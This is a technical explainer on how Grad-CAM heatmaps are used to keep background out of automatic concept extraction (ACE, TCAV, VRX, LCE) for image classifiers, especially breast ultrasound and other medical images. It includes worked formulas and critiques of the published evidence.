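# Using Grad-CAM heatmaps to keep the background out of concept extraction in medical image classifiers

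## How Grad-CAM and automatic concept extraction work

Concept extraction methods help explain image classifiers, which are neural networks trained to assign images to classes such as "malignant" or "benign". A typical method cuts many images of one class into pieces and groups the pieces that the classifier represents similarly. Each group is a concept, meant to match something a person can recognise, and the method scores how much that concept matters to the class. The concepts for photographs of police vans might be tyres and the word "Police", while a radiologist would hope to see the margin of a mass among the concepts for breast scans.

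Many of the image pieces come from irrelevant background, and in medicine a lesion may fill only a small part of the picture. Some researchers add a filter based on Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heatmap of the regions supporting a class. The filter allows concepts only from regions where the heatmap is high enough. Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2021) proposed such a filter for photographs of vehicles in *A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks*. Grad-CAM and concept extraction both use the same numbers inside the classifier.

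### What a convolutional classifier computes

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of brightness values. A convolutional neural network, the standard design for the classifiers discussed here, slides small grids of numbers called kernels across that image. At each position, the network multiplies each number in the kernel by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the image matches the kernel's pattern. *Convolutional neural networks*, an introduction for radiologists by Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues (2018), gives the examples of a kernel that detects horizontal edges and another that detects vertical ones.

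A layer contains many kernels, so it produces a stack of feature maps, each called a channel. The network then sets negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU (rectified linear unit). Pooling layers shrink the maps, most commonly by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, which halves the height and width. Later layers take the earlier maps as input, so their features become more complex as the grid becomes coarser.

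The network combines its last feature maps into one number per class, called the class score. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one.

A gradient is the rate at which one number changes when another changes slightly. Training uses the gradient of the error to adjust the kernels. Explanation methods keep the kernels fixed and compute the gradient of a class score with respect to the values in a feature map. If raising one value by 0.01 raises the "malignant" score by 0.03, the gradient at that point is 3. A negative gradient means that raising the value would lower the score.

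All the values that a layer produces for an image are also the coordinates of a single point in a space with one dimension per value. Concept extraction works in this feature space, where images that the network represents similarly are close together.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) built the Grad-CAM heatmap from the last convolutional layer, where features are specific enough to separate classes and each value still corresponds to a location in the image. The fully connected layers that follow lose this spatial information.

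The calculation begins with a weight for each feature map. Write *A^k* for the *k*-th map and *Z* for the number of positions in it. Let *g^k(i, j)* be the gradient of the score of class *c*, taken before softmax, with respect to the value in row *i* and column *j* of that map. The weight is the average gradient over all positions:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} g^k(i,j)$$

Grad-CAM then multiplies every map by its weight, adds the results position by position, and sets negative totals to zero:

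$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Take two feature maps of 2 × 2 positions, the first with weight 1 and the second with weight −0.5:

| Position | Map 1 | Map 2 | Weighted sum | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Only the top left cell supports the class. The two cells on the right hold evidence against it and the bottom left cell holds none, but Grad-CAM sets all three to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values because such pixels probably belong to other classes, and they found that the maps located objects less well without this step. A heatmap filter therefore removes evidence against a diagnosis along with the empty background.

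The heatmap is the same size as the feature maps, which is 14 × 14 in the classifiers VGG and AlexNet. Bilinear interpolation enlarges it to the size of the image by blending neighbouring values to fill in the new pixels. On an image 224 pixels wide, each original cell covers 16 × 16 pixels, so the heatmap is too coarse to trace the edge of a small lesion.

How precisely the heatmap accounts for the class score depends on the classifier. Some networks average each feature map and pass the averages directly to a final linear layer. Class activation mapping (CAM), an older method, works only on these networks. Their class score is a weighted sum of the feature-map averages, which can be rewritten as an average over positions, so each position has an exact share of the score. For these networks, Grad-CAM's weighted sum gives the same map as CAM, up to a constant factor. In networks with more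 layers between the feature maps and the score, Grad-CAM's weights are a linear approximation to what those layers do.

Selvaraju and colleagues also compared Grad-CAM heatmaps with a slower test, in which they masked patches of an image one at a time and recorded how much the class score changed. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation with this test was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a pixel-level method. Grad-CAM's correlation was the highest of the three but still weak.

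Another of their tests is closer to the heatmap filter. They kept the parts of each heatmap above 15% of its maximum, drew a box around the largest connected region and compared it with the true position of the object. With the VGG-16 network the error was 56.5%, slightly lower than CAM's 57.2%. The 56.5% includes the 30.4% of images that the network misclassified. Among the images it classified correctly, the box was wrong in more than a third.

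Grad-CAM is still widely used despite these limitations. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* (Bhati, Neha and Amiruzzaman, 2024), which reviews more than 400 papers on medical imaging, lists CAM and Grad-CAM among the most popular methods.

### Concept activation vectors and the TCAV score

A heatmap explains one image. If it highlights the ears in a picture of a cat, a viewer still does not know how much ears matter to the class "cat". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) addressed this in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* with a method called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV).

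The user collects example images of a concept, say striped objects, and a set of random images. The user then runs both sets through the classifier and records its features at one layer. A linear model learns a boundary between the features of the striped images and those of the random images. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

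The next step measures whether a small move in that direction would raise the class score. For an image *x*, let *f(x)* be its features at the chosen layer, *h_k* the function that turns those features into the score for class *k*, and *v* the concept activation vector, scaled to length one. The sensitivity is the gradient of the score multiplied by the vector:

$$S(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v$$

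The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this number is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of class-}k\text{ images with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of class-}k\text{ images}}$$

Suppose a class has four images whose sensitivities to a concept are 0.6, 0.2, 0.3 and −0.8. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The −0.8 is the largest effect, but it counts the same as each of the others. A high score therefore means that most images have a positive sensitivity to the concept, but it doesn't measure how strong the effect is.

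Any set of images, even a random one, yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times, with different random images, and kept a concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5.

To check TCAV against a known answer, its developers trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed on each picture. In some training sets the word always matched the picture, and in others it was often wrong. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions then showed roughly whether it had relied on the picture or the word. TCAV scores closely tracked this accuracy. Fifty online workers who judged the same question from heatmaps were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The heatmaps came from two gradient methods other than Grad-CAM, so this result is not direct evidence against it.

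Kim and colleagues also tried TCAV on a classifier that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the signs that doctors use had high TCAV scores. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm typical of a higher grade also scored fairly high, which is consistent with the classifier often grading mild cases as moderate.

The vectors also have weaknesses. *Explaining Explainability* (2024), which studied them on synthetic images, reports that vectors for the same concept can be inconsistent between layers, that a vector can mix its concept with others, and that it can depend on where in the image the concept appears.

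### ACE

TCAV can test only the concepts that someone has collected. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, automated the collection with a method called ACE. It takes a trained classifier and a set of images from one class, and returns a list of concepts with their scores. They tested it on Inception-V3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used 50 training images from each of 100 randomly chosen classes.

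ACE starts by dividing every image into superpixels, small connected regions of similar pixels. *SEEDS* (2013) traces the idea to Ren and Malik, who in 2003 defined superpixels as an over-segmentation, with more pieces than objects. Ghorbani and colleagues ran a fast algorithm called SLIC three times on each image, for 15, 50 and 80 segments, so fifty images give 7,250 segments. The coarse division tends to capture whole objects, and the finer ones parts and textures. The researchers considered networks that segment an image by meaning, but these were slower and most could not work at several resolutions. The drawback of superpixels is that some segments are meaningless and others mix several things.

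The classifier accepts only images of a fixed size, so Ghorbani and colleagues enlarged each segment without preserving its proportions and filled the space around it with a uniform grey. They then passed the segments through the classifier, recorded their features at a late layer, and treated the distance between two segments' features as a measure of how different the segments look.

The k-means clustering algorithm sorted the segments into 25 groups. ACE keeps the 40 segments nearest the centre of each group and drops the rest as outliers, so at most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments remain. It also drops any group that doesn't meet at least one of three conditions: its segments come from more than half of the images; they come from more than a quarter of the images and outnumber the images; or there are more than twice as many segments as images. Since there are 50 images and a trimmed group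 has at most 40 segments, the last two conditions can be met only if segments are counted before trimming.

Finally, the segments in each surviving group serve as the examples for a concept activation vector, and the TCAV score ranks the concepts.

The researchers tested ACE's concepts on people and on the classifier. Thirty participants looked at sets of six images and picked the one that did not belong. They were right 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% of the time with concepts that humans had labelled. In another task, they chose between four segments of one concept and four random segments from the same class, and picked the concept 95.6% of the time. When they described the concept in one word, 56% on average used the most common word or a synonym. These results show that the concepts look coherent to people, but a group of asphalt patches would pass these tests as easily as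 a group of wheels.

In tests on 1,000 new images, the five highest-ranked concepts alone brought the classifier's accuracy to within 80% of its original level. Removing those five made it misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly. The researchers also pasted segments of the top four concepts at random positions on a blank image. The classifier assigned more than 80% of these collages to the right class for 20 of the 100 classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. The top concepts therefore carry information that the classifier uses, at least on photographs.

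Later researchers objected mainly to the segments. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, point out that SLIC divides the image without using the classifier, so a segment may not correspond to anything the classifier represents. They add that an enlarged patch surrounded by grey has lost its original scale and is unlike any training image. *CRAFT* (2022) shows examples in which the fill colour appears to bias the concepts. *Towards Human Understandable Multi Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) describes ACE's concepts as understandable but raises the same problem with the fill around the segments.

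Vielhaben and colleagues also deleted concepts in order of importance from images in ten ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell faster when they deleted their concepts than when they deleted ACE's, which suggests that their concepts better match what the classifier computes. The comparison somewhat disadvantages ACE because it ranks concepts once per class, while their method ranks them for each image.

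Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the classifier computes. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how it can differ from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. For a classifier's "rabbit" class, CRAFT ranked the head as the top concept, while the paper's method, which checks concepts against the classifier's predictions, ranked the fur of the body first. Most people would find the head more convincing, but that isn't evidence that the classifier relies on it.

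### Two kinds of background

Background enters ACE at the first step, because SLIC divides the whole image before the classifier has processed any of it. The later steps favour segments that recur across images. Ghorbani and colleagues explain the rule against rare groups with photographs of police vans. Grass that appears in a single photograph should drop out, while asphalt appears in almost every photograph and should form a coherent group. The rule therefore keeps background that is common across images. This problem should be worse in medical images because they are more uniform than ordinary photographs, and every chest X-ray contains ribs and shoulders.

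The number of images also matters. Ghorbani and colleagues found that 50 per class were enough, but when Ge and colleagues ran ACE on 50 pictures of ambulances, its concepts fell mostly on the background.

In principle, the TCAV score filters out background concepts at the end. It did so for the police van, where asphalt appeared as a concept but scored as unimportant. By then, however, asphalt had taken up one of only 25 groups. Scoring cannot recover a small lesion whose segments never formed a group of their own.

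Other backgrounds also score high. In one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three separate concepts with similarly high TCAV scores. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball, and 48 of the 50 training images that the researchers inspected contained a jersey. A classifier learns whatever predicts the label. It may therefore use background colour, which Ghorbani and colleagues had given as an example of something unnecessary for a correct prediction, even if a person could name the object without it.

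The classifier ignores the asphalt behind a police van but appears to use the ocean surfaces, which are also background. Researchers cannot tell from a picture alone whether the classifier uses the background, so they have to change it and see whether the prediction changes.

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested how much classifiers rely on backgrounds, using ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and vehicles. They cut out the foreground objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from either the same class or a random class. Both versions contain the same pasted object, so any drop in accuracy from the first to the second measures reliance on a matching background. The drop was 6 to 14 percentage points for classifiers trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 for classifiers trained only on the nine classes. Networks trained on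 backgrounds alone, with the object removed, reached about 40 to 50% accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 11% for guessing. For roughly 35% of the images, the classifiers needed the background to get the answer right.

Concept vectors can also encode background. In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 concepts in seven network designs by placing objects on new backgrounds. They found that concept vectors often worked worse on some backgrounds than on others, and they trace this bias to two sources, the example images and the classifier. If animals in the example images always stand on grass, the vector may partly encode grass, and examples with random backgrounds can correct that. If the bias persists after this correction, it probably comes from the classifier. ACE cuts away most of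 the surroundings, which should help, though a coarse segment can still contain both object and background.

Background concepts can remain even with better segmentation. *ConceptScope* (2025) notes that a newer method using SAM, a powerful general segmentation model, still returns concepts such as "sky" alongside "airplane". ConceptScope's own method keeps all the concepts and sorts them into target, context and bias.

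Filtering out background that the classifier ignores leaves room for other concepts without making the explanation less faithful. If the classifier uses the background, however, removing it makes the explanation tidier but less faithful, and may hide a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease.

How a researcher defines the foreground, the region allowed to supply concepts, therefore affects whether concept extraction can reveal a classifier's bias. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, and its heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In their training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they balanced the genders in these images, accuracy on a fairer test set rose from 82% to 90%. A filter based on the original heatmaps would have kept the faces, which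 were evidence of the bias, whereas a hand-drawn mask around the uniform and stethoscope would have removed them. Similarly, a lung mask always removes a marker printed in the corner of a chest X-ray, but an accurate Grad-CAM heatmap keeps the marker if the classifier uses it to support the diagnosis.

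## The original filter: concepts for vehicle images

Ge and colleagues use only the heatmap to define the foreground, without an outline of the vehicle. Their filter is one step in the visual reasoning explanation framework (VRX), which explains why a classifier chose one class over another, such as "fire engine" over "ambulance". They tested VRX mainly on Xception and GoogLeNet, two classifiers trained on ImageNet.

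Ge and colleagues introduced the filter because ACE had placed most of its ambulance concepts on the background, which they attributed to having only 50 images. That may not be the whole explanation, since 50 images per class were enough for Ghorbani and colleagues and are also the default in *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE. Ambulances may be a difficult class because most of them appear against similar streets. Running ACE on several hundred ambulance images would help show whether the small sample was the cause, but Ge and colleagues report no such test.

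### From heatmap to mask

The filter starts with the Grad-CAM heatmap *M* for the class, enlarged to the size of the image *I*. A threshold τ turns the heatmap into a mask of zeros and ones:

$$\bar{M}(x,y) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } M(x,y) < \tau \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The filter then multiplies the image by the mask, pixel by pixel:

$$\bar{I} = I \times \bar{M}$$

Suppose four neighbouring pixels have brightness 120, 80, 200 and 60, and heatmap values 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With τ = 0.5, the first two keep their brightness and the other two become 0 (black). The third pixel becomes black even though it was the brightest, because the filter compares only the heatmap values with τ.

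In Ge and colleagues' pipeline diagram, the filter comes before all of ACE's steps, so ACE runs on the masked images. Image regions that the mask removes cannot form concepts, so TCAV scoring cannot correct a mistake in the heatmap.

The only evidence for the filter is one figure showing the top three ambulance concepts with and without it. With the filter, the concepts lie more clearly on the vehicle. Ge and colleagues give no value for τ and no numerical comparison, such as the share of segments that fall on the ambulance in each condition. Masking also guarantees some of the improvement, because concepts can hardly come from a background that has been blacked out. The figure suggests that the heatmaps landed on the ambulances, but it cannot show whether the new concepts are more faithful to the classifier than the old ones.

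### What the concepts feed

VRX needs concepts on the vehicle because it then analyses how they are arranged. A diagram of how patches of road are arranged would do little to explain why a vehicle is not a fire engine.

For each class, VRX stores the top concepts and the average features of each. It then cuts a new image into pieces and counts a concept as present if the features of any piece are close enough to that concept's average (the published text reverses this comparison, presumably by mistake). The concepts become the nodes of a graph, with links between every pair. Each link records where the two concepts are in the image and has a learned weight for how much one depends on the other. VRX builds one graph for every candidate class, with a placeholder for any concept it doesn't find.

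A graph neural network, which passes information along the links, turns these graphs into class probabilities. Ge and colleagues trained it on 400 images per class to reproduce the original classifier's output. During training they randomly hid one detected concept, so the network would also learn how the classifier responds when a part is missing.

VRX then gives each concept and each link a contribution score. Like Grad-CAM, it multiplies values inside a network by the gradient of the class score, but it uses the graph network that imitates the classifier instead of the classifier itself. The explanation therefore depends on the heatmap, on ACE, on the matching of pieces to concepts and on how well the graph network imitates the classifier.

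### The correction experiment

Ge and colleagues edited images that Xception had misclassified. In one, Xception mistook a fire engine for an ambulance, and VRX scored the wheels as evidence against "fire engine". When the researchers replaced the wheel patch with a higher-scoring patch of the same concept from another fire engine, Xception classified the image correctly.

Of 119 misclassified images, only 5 were still wrong after edits guided by VRX. When random patches were pasted in instead, 117 stayed wrong. In another comparison, the bad concepts were left alone and good ones were swapped for equally good ones from other images of the same class, and 115 stayed wrong.

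These numbers are good evidence that VRX can find a patch whose replacement changes the prediction. They don't show how much the filter contributed, because no comparison used concepts from unfiltered ACE. The two controls also don't rule out a simpler explanation. The guided edit adds a patch chosen for its strong support of the correct class, and such a patch might raise the score wherever it is placed. Ghorbani and colleagues had already found that classifiers often recognise a class from its top segments scattered over a blank image. Pasting the good wheels over a neutral part of the fire engine would have tested this explanation.

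In another experiment, Ge and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of toy buses, tanks and other military vehicles, with each class shown in only one pose. Its accuracy was 50% on a test set with three poses. VRX attributed most of the errors to the arrangement of the concepts rather than the concepts themselves. Adding 450 images of the military vehicles in all three poses raised accuracy to 60%, while adding 450 in the original pose left it at 50%. This supports VRX's diagnosis, but the experiment again didn't compare results with and without the filter.

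### A small lesion on a coarse heatmap

An ambulance usually fills much of its photograph, so a coarse mask can cover it reasonably well. Many lesions take up far less of the image. A common input size for medical classifiers is 224 × 224 pixels, and some networks reduce this to a heatmap of only 7 × 7 cells, each covering 32 × 32 pixels. A nodule of 10 × 10 pixels has about a tenth of the area of one cell, or 0.2% of the image.

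Suppose the classifier detects the nodule and the heatmap is perfect at its own resolution, with a value of 1 in the cell containing the nodule and 0 in all the others. Bilinear interpolation turns this cell into a peak at the cell's centre that falls to zero 32 pixels away in each direction. The peak is the same wherever the nodule is in the cell. The table shows what the filter keeps at three thresholds and what happens to a nodule in the corner of the cell.

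| Threshold τ | Area kept (pixels) | Greatest width (pixels) | Part of the corner nodule kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 2,740 | 58 | all |
| 0.5 | about 630 | 32 | about a fifth |
| 0.8 | about 90 | 13 | none |

A low threshold keeps the whole nodule, but the nodule makes up less than 4% of the region. The rest is nearby tissue, and ACE may well build its concepts from that. A high threshold gives a small region that misses the nodule entirely, even though the heatmap highlights the correct cell. Real heatmaps usually have several active cells, which makes the region larger and the outcome less predictable.

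The filter's effect also depends on the scale of the heatmap. If a researcher rescales every heatmap so that its maximum is 1, the filter always keeps part of the image, even when the image has almost no evidence for the class. Without rescaling, the same τ could black out the whole image. Ge and colleagues don't specify whether they rescaled their heatmaps.

The mask also does not make ACE's segments any finer. At the finest setting, with 80 segments, an average segment of a 224 × 224 image covers 627 pixels, almost exactly the area of the whole region kept at τ = 0.5. SLIC spreads its starting points evenly over the image, including the black part, so only about one of the 80 would fall inside the region. The nodule would still share a segment with other tissue covering several times its area. To get smaller segments, a researcher would have to crop the image to the region or run SLIC only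 inside it.

The edge of the mask can also distort the segments. SLIC tends to place segment boundaries along strong contrasts. In an ultrasound image, the margin of a mass can be faint, while the change from grey tissue to black mask is abrupt. A segment may therefore follow the outline of the heatmap rather than the anatomy. The black area can also produce its own segments. Because these look the same in every image, they would easily pass ACE's test for recurring groups unless the researcher discarded them. Blacked-out pixels may also affect the classifier, as ACE's grey fill may.

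A published sweep over τ would show how much these choices matter. *Region-CAM* (2025), which develops a more precise class heatmap, includes such a sweep for photographs. It plots the overlap between the highlighted region and the true object across a range of thresholds, and gives localisation results at steps of 0.01.

*A Sneak Attack on Segmentation of Medical Images* (2022) describes another useful check for medical images. It filters tumour images with their Grad-CAM heatmaps, retrains the same classifier from scratch on what is left, and does the same with images filtered by the true tumour outline. If the classifier trained on heatmap-filtered images does much worse than the original, the filter has removed useful information. A good result is harder to interpret, because a retrained classifier may learn to use features that the original ignored.

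### Selecting feature maps instead of pixels

Grad-CAM can also guide concept extraction without a mask. *CX-ToM* (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021) treats each feature map in the last convolutional layer as a possible instance of a concept and uses Grad-CAM to locate the corresponding image region. It ranks the regions by Grad-CAM's weights, keeps the top few for each class, clusters them and uses TCAV to find the concepts that matter to each class. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) describes a similar selection step in CoCoX, a related method.

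This approach avoids the black border and the threshold τ, although someone still has to decide how many regions to keep. It also differs in what it filters, because Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight. A map with a high weight can therefore contribute a region of background if it is active there. Akula and colleagues found 57 concepts across 80 ImageNet classes, but they had to remove noisy ones by hand because they could not find an automatic method.

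They used the concepts to tell people what would have to change in an image for the classifier to choose another class, for example removing the bumps from a toad to make it a frog. Participants without a background in computer vision then tried to predict the classifier's output on new images. They scored 69% after seeing these explanations, 29% after seeing Grad-CAM heatmaps and 21% after seeing no explanation. The heatmaps helped people little as explanations, even though the better explanations were built from material selected with Grad-CAM. As with VRX, the study tested the complete system and not the selection step on its own.

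### Medical uses

*A Cognitive Explainer for Fetal ultrasound images classifier Based on Medical Concepts* (2022) applies the VRX filter directly to medical images, for classifiers that recognise the standard views of a fetus in mid-pregnancy scans. Most superpixels in these scans are background, so the method uses Grad-CAM to keep the foreground before it extracts concepts, and then links the concepts in a graph. The data came from two hospitals, and five doctors reviewed the explanations. The study reports the graph network's accuracy, but it gives no threshold and does not compare results with and without the filter. It shows that the procedure can run on ultrasound images, but the filter's own effect remains unmeasured there too.

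Some later work on concept graphs does not use the filter. In *Concept-induced Graph Perception Model for Interpretable Diagnosis*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues built a classifier for skin and breast ultrasound images that learns during training which regions belong to each concept. It needs no gradient heatmap afterwards, but experts must label the training images with the concepts.

A medical method that predates VRX avoids several of the problems with a coarse mask. Fang, Kuang and colleagues (2020), in *Concept-based Explanation for Fine-grained Images and Its Application in Infectious Keratitis Classification*, studied photographs of infected corneas. Their Grad-CAM heatmaps had 7 × 7 cells for images of 224 × 224 pixels, as in the nodule example. They added two more detailed maps, one from guided backpropagation and one outlining the cornea and lesion from U-Net, a widely used segmentation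 network, so both anatomy and the heatmap define the foreground.

Fang and colleagues used the combined map to score about 450,000 overlapping rectangles per image, and kept those in the top half for both the average score and its variance. Clustering reduced these to ten patches, which they cut from the original high-resolution photograph instead of blacking out the rest of the image. Small signs of disease therefore kept their detail, and no patch had an artificial black edge. They then grouped the patches from all the images into 32 concepts. In a few examples compared with a physician's reading, these concepts matched particular signs, while ACE's were too coarse to separate one kind of infection from another.

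Fang and colleagues also fed the patches back into the classifier. Its accuracy on 919 test images was 78.56% without the patches, 80.52% with all of them and 84.78% with only those from the 12 concepts most specific to one class. The last figure is probably optimistic. They tried six numbers of concepts, and accuracy varied between 80.73% and 84.78% with no clear trend. They describe only a training set and a test set, so they may have used the test images to choose the number of concepts. They also never removed the three maps one at a time, so the gain could come more from the U-Net outline or the high-resolution patches than from Grad-CAM.

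## Breast ultrasound: heatmaps that tell a segmentation model where to look

To guide concept extraction, a researcher can also pass a Grad-CAM heatmap's highest points to a segmentation model rather than cut the image along the heatmap's edge. The segmentation model then draws the outline. Kong, Gong and Wang (2024) did this for breast ultrasound with their Lesion Concept Explainer (LCE). They also measured their results with and without guidance, whereas Ge and colleagues supported their filter with a single figure.

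In LCE, a "concept" is a single region of a single image. LCE doesn't group similar regions from different images as ACE does, so it cannot show that jagged margins matter to the malignant class in general. *Towards Human Understandable Multi Dimensional Concept Discovery* draws the same distinction for another explanation method built on a segmentation model. Kong and colleagues' results therefore apply to choosing the regions that may become concepts, but not to ACE's clustering or TCAV scores.

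### How LCE proposes regions

LCE builds on EAC, a method for photographs that Sun, Ma and colleagues proposed in *Explain Any Concept* (2023). EAC relies on the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which was trained on about 1.1 billion masks on 11 million photographs. A mask marks the pixels that belong to one object or part. SAM draws a mask around whatever a user indicates with a point or a box, and without a prompt it divides the whole image into masks. EAC treats each mask as a concept and scores it by hiding parts of the image and recording how the prediction changes.

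SAM performs poorly on ultrasound images, which look very different from photographs. Kong and colleagues therefore used SAM-Med2D, a version of SAM that Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2023) adapted to medicine with 4.6 million images and 19.7 million masks. Cheng and colleagues measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true masks, divided by the sum of their areas. With one point as a prompt, SAM-Med2D scored 74.8 out of 100 on ultrasound images and the original SAM scored 15.8.

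LCE takes its prompts from two attribution methods, Grad-CAM and LIME. It passes a preset selection of the highest-valued points in the Grad-CAM heatmap to SAM-Med2D. LIME divides the image into superpixels, hides different combinations of them and records the classifier's output each time. It then fits a linear model to these outputs, in which each coefficient estimates how much a superpixel supports the class. LCE draws a box around each superpixel and passes these boxes to SAM-Med2D too.

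The two sets of prompts often produce nearly identical masks. When two masks overlap by more than 90%, LCE discards the smaller one. Kong and colleagues don't specify how they calculate this percentage. If it is a share of the smaller mask, the rule would delete any small region that lies inside a larger one, such as a cluster of calcium deposits inside a mass.

### Prompting compared with masking

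In the VRX filter, the heatmap determines the shape of the foreground. In LCE it supplies only positions, and SAM-Med2D supplies the shape.

This helps most with lesions larger than a heatmap cell. Suppose a round mass is 80 pixels wide in a 224 × 224 image, and only one cell of a 7 × 7 heatmap is active, near the centre of the mass. A VRX mask with a threshold of 0.5 would keep about 630 pixels, an eighth of the mass. A single point there could be enough for SAM-Med2D to outline the whole mass.

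Prompting helps less with a very small lesion. If a nodule 10 pixels wide is in the corner of the active cell, the heatmap peaks at the cell's centre, 6 pixels from the nodule both horizontally and vertically. SAM-Med2D would then receive a point on the surrounding tissue. Its Dice scores don't reflect this problem, because Cheng and colleagues always took the first point from inside the true object. Their boxes also enclosed the true object to within five pixels, while LIME's boxes enclose superpixels that may contain only part of a lesion.

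The neat outlines are less faithful to the classifier under study, because SAM-Med2D learned them from masks drawn by people, without any information about that classifier. If the classifier relies on the shadow beneath a mass, a point on the edge of the mass may still produce a mask of the mass itself. Both the heatmap and the anatomy therefore shape the foreground in LCE, and a reader can't tell from a picture of the final region which of the two determined it.

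Kong and colleagues tested LCE on BUSI, a public set of 780 breast ultrasound images. *SA-Med2D-20M Dataset* (2023) lists BUSI as part of the collection used to develop SAM-Med2D. Cheng and colleagues trained the model on a random 80% of the collection's images, so its training data probably included the lesion outlines for most of BUSI. The collection has only 2,968 ultrasound images, and it contains masks only for structures that the original annotators had outlined, which in BUSI are the lesions. SAM-Med2D may therefore return the lesion even when given a poor prompt near it.

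On a breast ultrasound set that Cheng and colleagues kept out of training, the one-point Dice score was 36.0. It rose to 61.8 when they removed the adapter layers they had added for medical images.

### Scoring regions with Shapley values

LCE scores its regions with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's payoff among its players according to what each player adds. Here the players are the image regions and the payoff is the classifier's probability for the class.

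Let *u(S)* be that probability when only the regions in the set *S* are visible. Adding region *i* changes it by *u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S)*. The Shapley value of region *i*, out of *n* regions, averages this change over all sets that don't contain it, giving each size of set equal weight:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{k}^{-1}\sum_{|S|=k,\ i\notin S}\left[u(S\cup\{i\})-u(S)\right]$$

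Suppose LCE has found a mass and the shadow beneath it. The probability of "malignant" is 0.2 with both hidden, 0.7 with only the mass visible, 0.4 with only the shadow visible and 0.8 with both visible. The mass adds 0.5 when it appears first and 0.4 when the shadow is already visible, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. The shadow adds 0.2 when it appears first and 0.1 when the mass is already visible, so its value is 0.15. Shapley values always add up to the difference between showing every region and showing none, which here is 0.6.

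This step gives LCE a check that the VRX mask lacks. If a misplaced prompt produces a region that the classifier does not use, hiding that region should barely change the prediction, so the region will get a low score. The check cannot recover a region that neither Grad-CAM nor LIME highlighted.

The number of possible sets doubles with every added region. Sun and colleagues found that scoring one photograph directly on the classifier took more than 24 hours, so they fitted a small substitute network to each photograph, which reduced the time to about four minutes. LCE limits the number of regions in advance and can query the classifier itself, so its scores don't depend on how well a substitute matches the original.

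### An all-black image that looks benign

Computing *u(S)* requires replacing the hidden regions with something, commonly black. But Kong and colleagues found that their classifier gave an all-black image a 96% probability of being benign, even though only 56% of BUSI's images are benign. They point out that benign tumours look much like the black blocks used for masking.

Such a result undermines the Shapley values. Suppose the classifier gives a benign scan a 0.97 probability of "benign", and still gives 0.96 when all the regions are hidden and the image is black. The values must add up to the difference of 0.01. Even if the classifier relies heavily on the smooth outline of the mass, the outline would receive almost no credit, because the classifier already scores the black image as benign. Malignant scans have the opposite problem. The black image's probability of "malignant" can be at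 most 0.04, so the revealed regions share nearly the whole probability of "malignant" among them.

Kong and colleagues replaced the black with random pixels drawn from a normal distribution with the dataset's mean and variance. This removes the obvious resemblance to a dark mass, but random noise isn't necessarily neutral. Its pixels are independent of their neighbours, unlike those in a real scan, and the classifier wasn't trained on such a texture. The natural check would be to run the classifier on pure noise and report its class probabilities, but the paper doesn't do this.

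The finding matters for any filter that blacks out the background. In the nodule example from the previous section, a threshold of 0.5 left about 630 of 50,176 pixels visible, so almost 99% of the filtered image was black. This breast classifier might classify such an image as benign whatever the remaining pixels showed. If a researcher ran it on filtered scans to check whether they still contained the relevant evidence, a benign result would show little either way.

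Concept scores could go wrong in a similar way. If the black segments form a concept in ACE, a classifier that associates black with benign tumours could give it a high TCAV score. The filter would then have added a concept that wasn't in any of the original scans.

A hidden region's outline can also reveal information. Blacking out a malignant mass exactly along its margin leaves a dark shape with the same margin, while blacking out a smooth oval leaves a shape that resembles a cyst. *Towards Human Understandable Multi Dimensional Concept Discovery* avoids a fill colour in most of the network. The network receives the mask along with the image, and from the second layer onwards it discards values that depend only on hidden pixels. The edges still require a compromise, because the first layer's kernels extend slightly beyond the mask.

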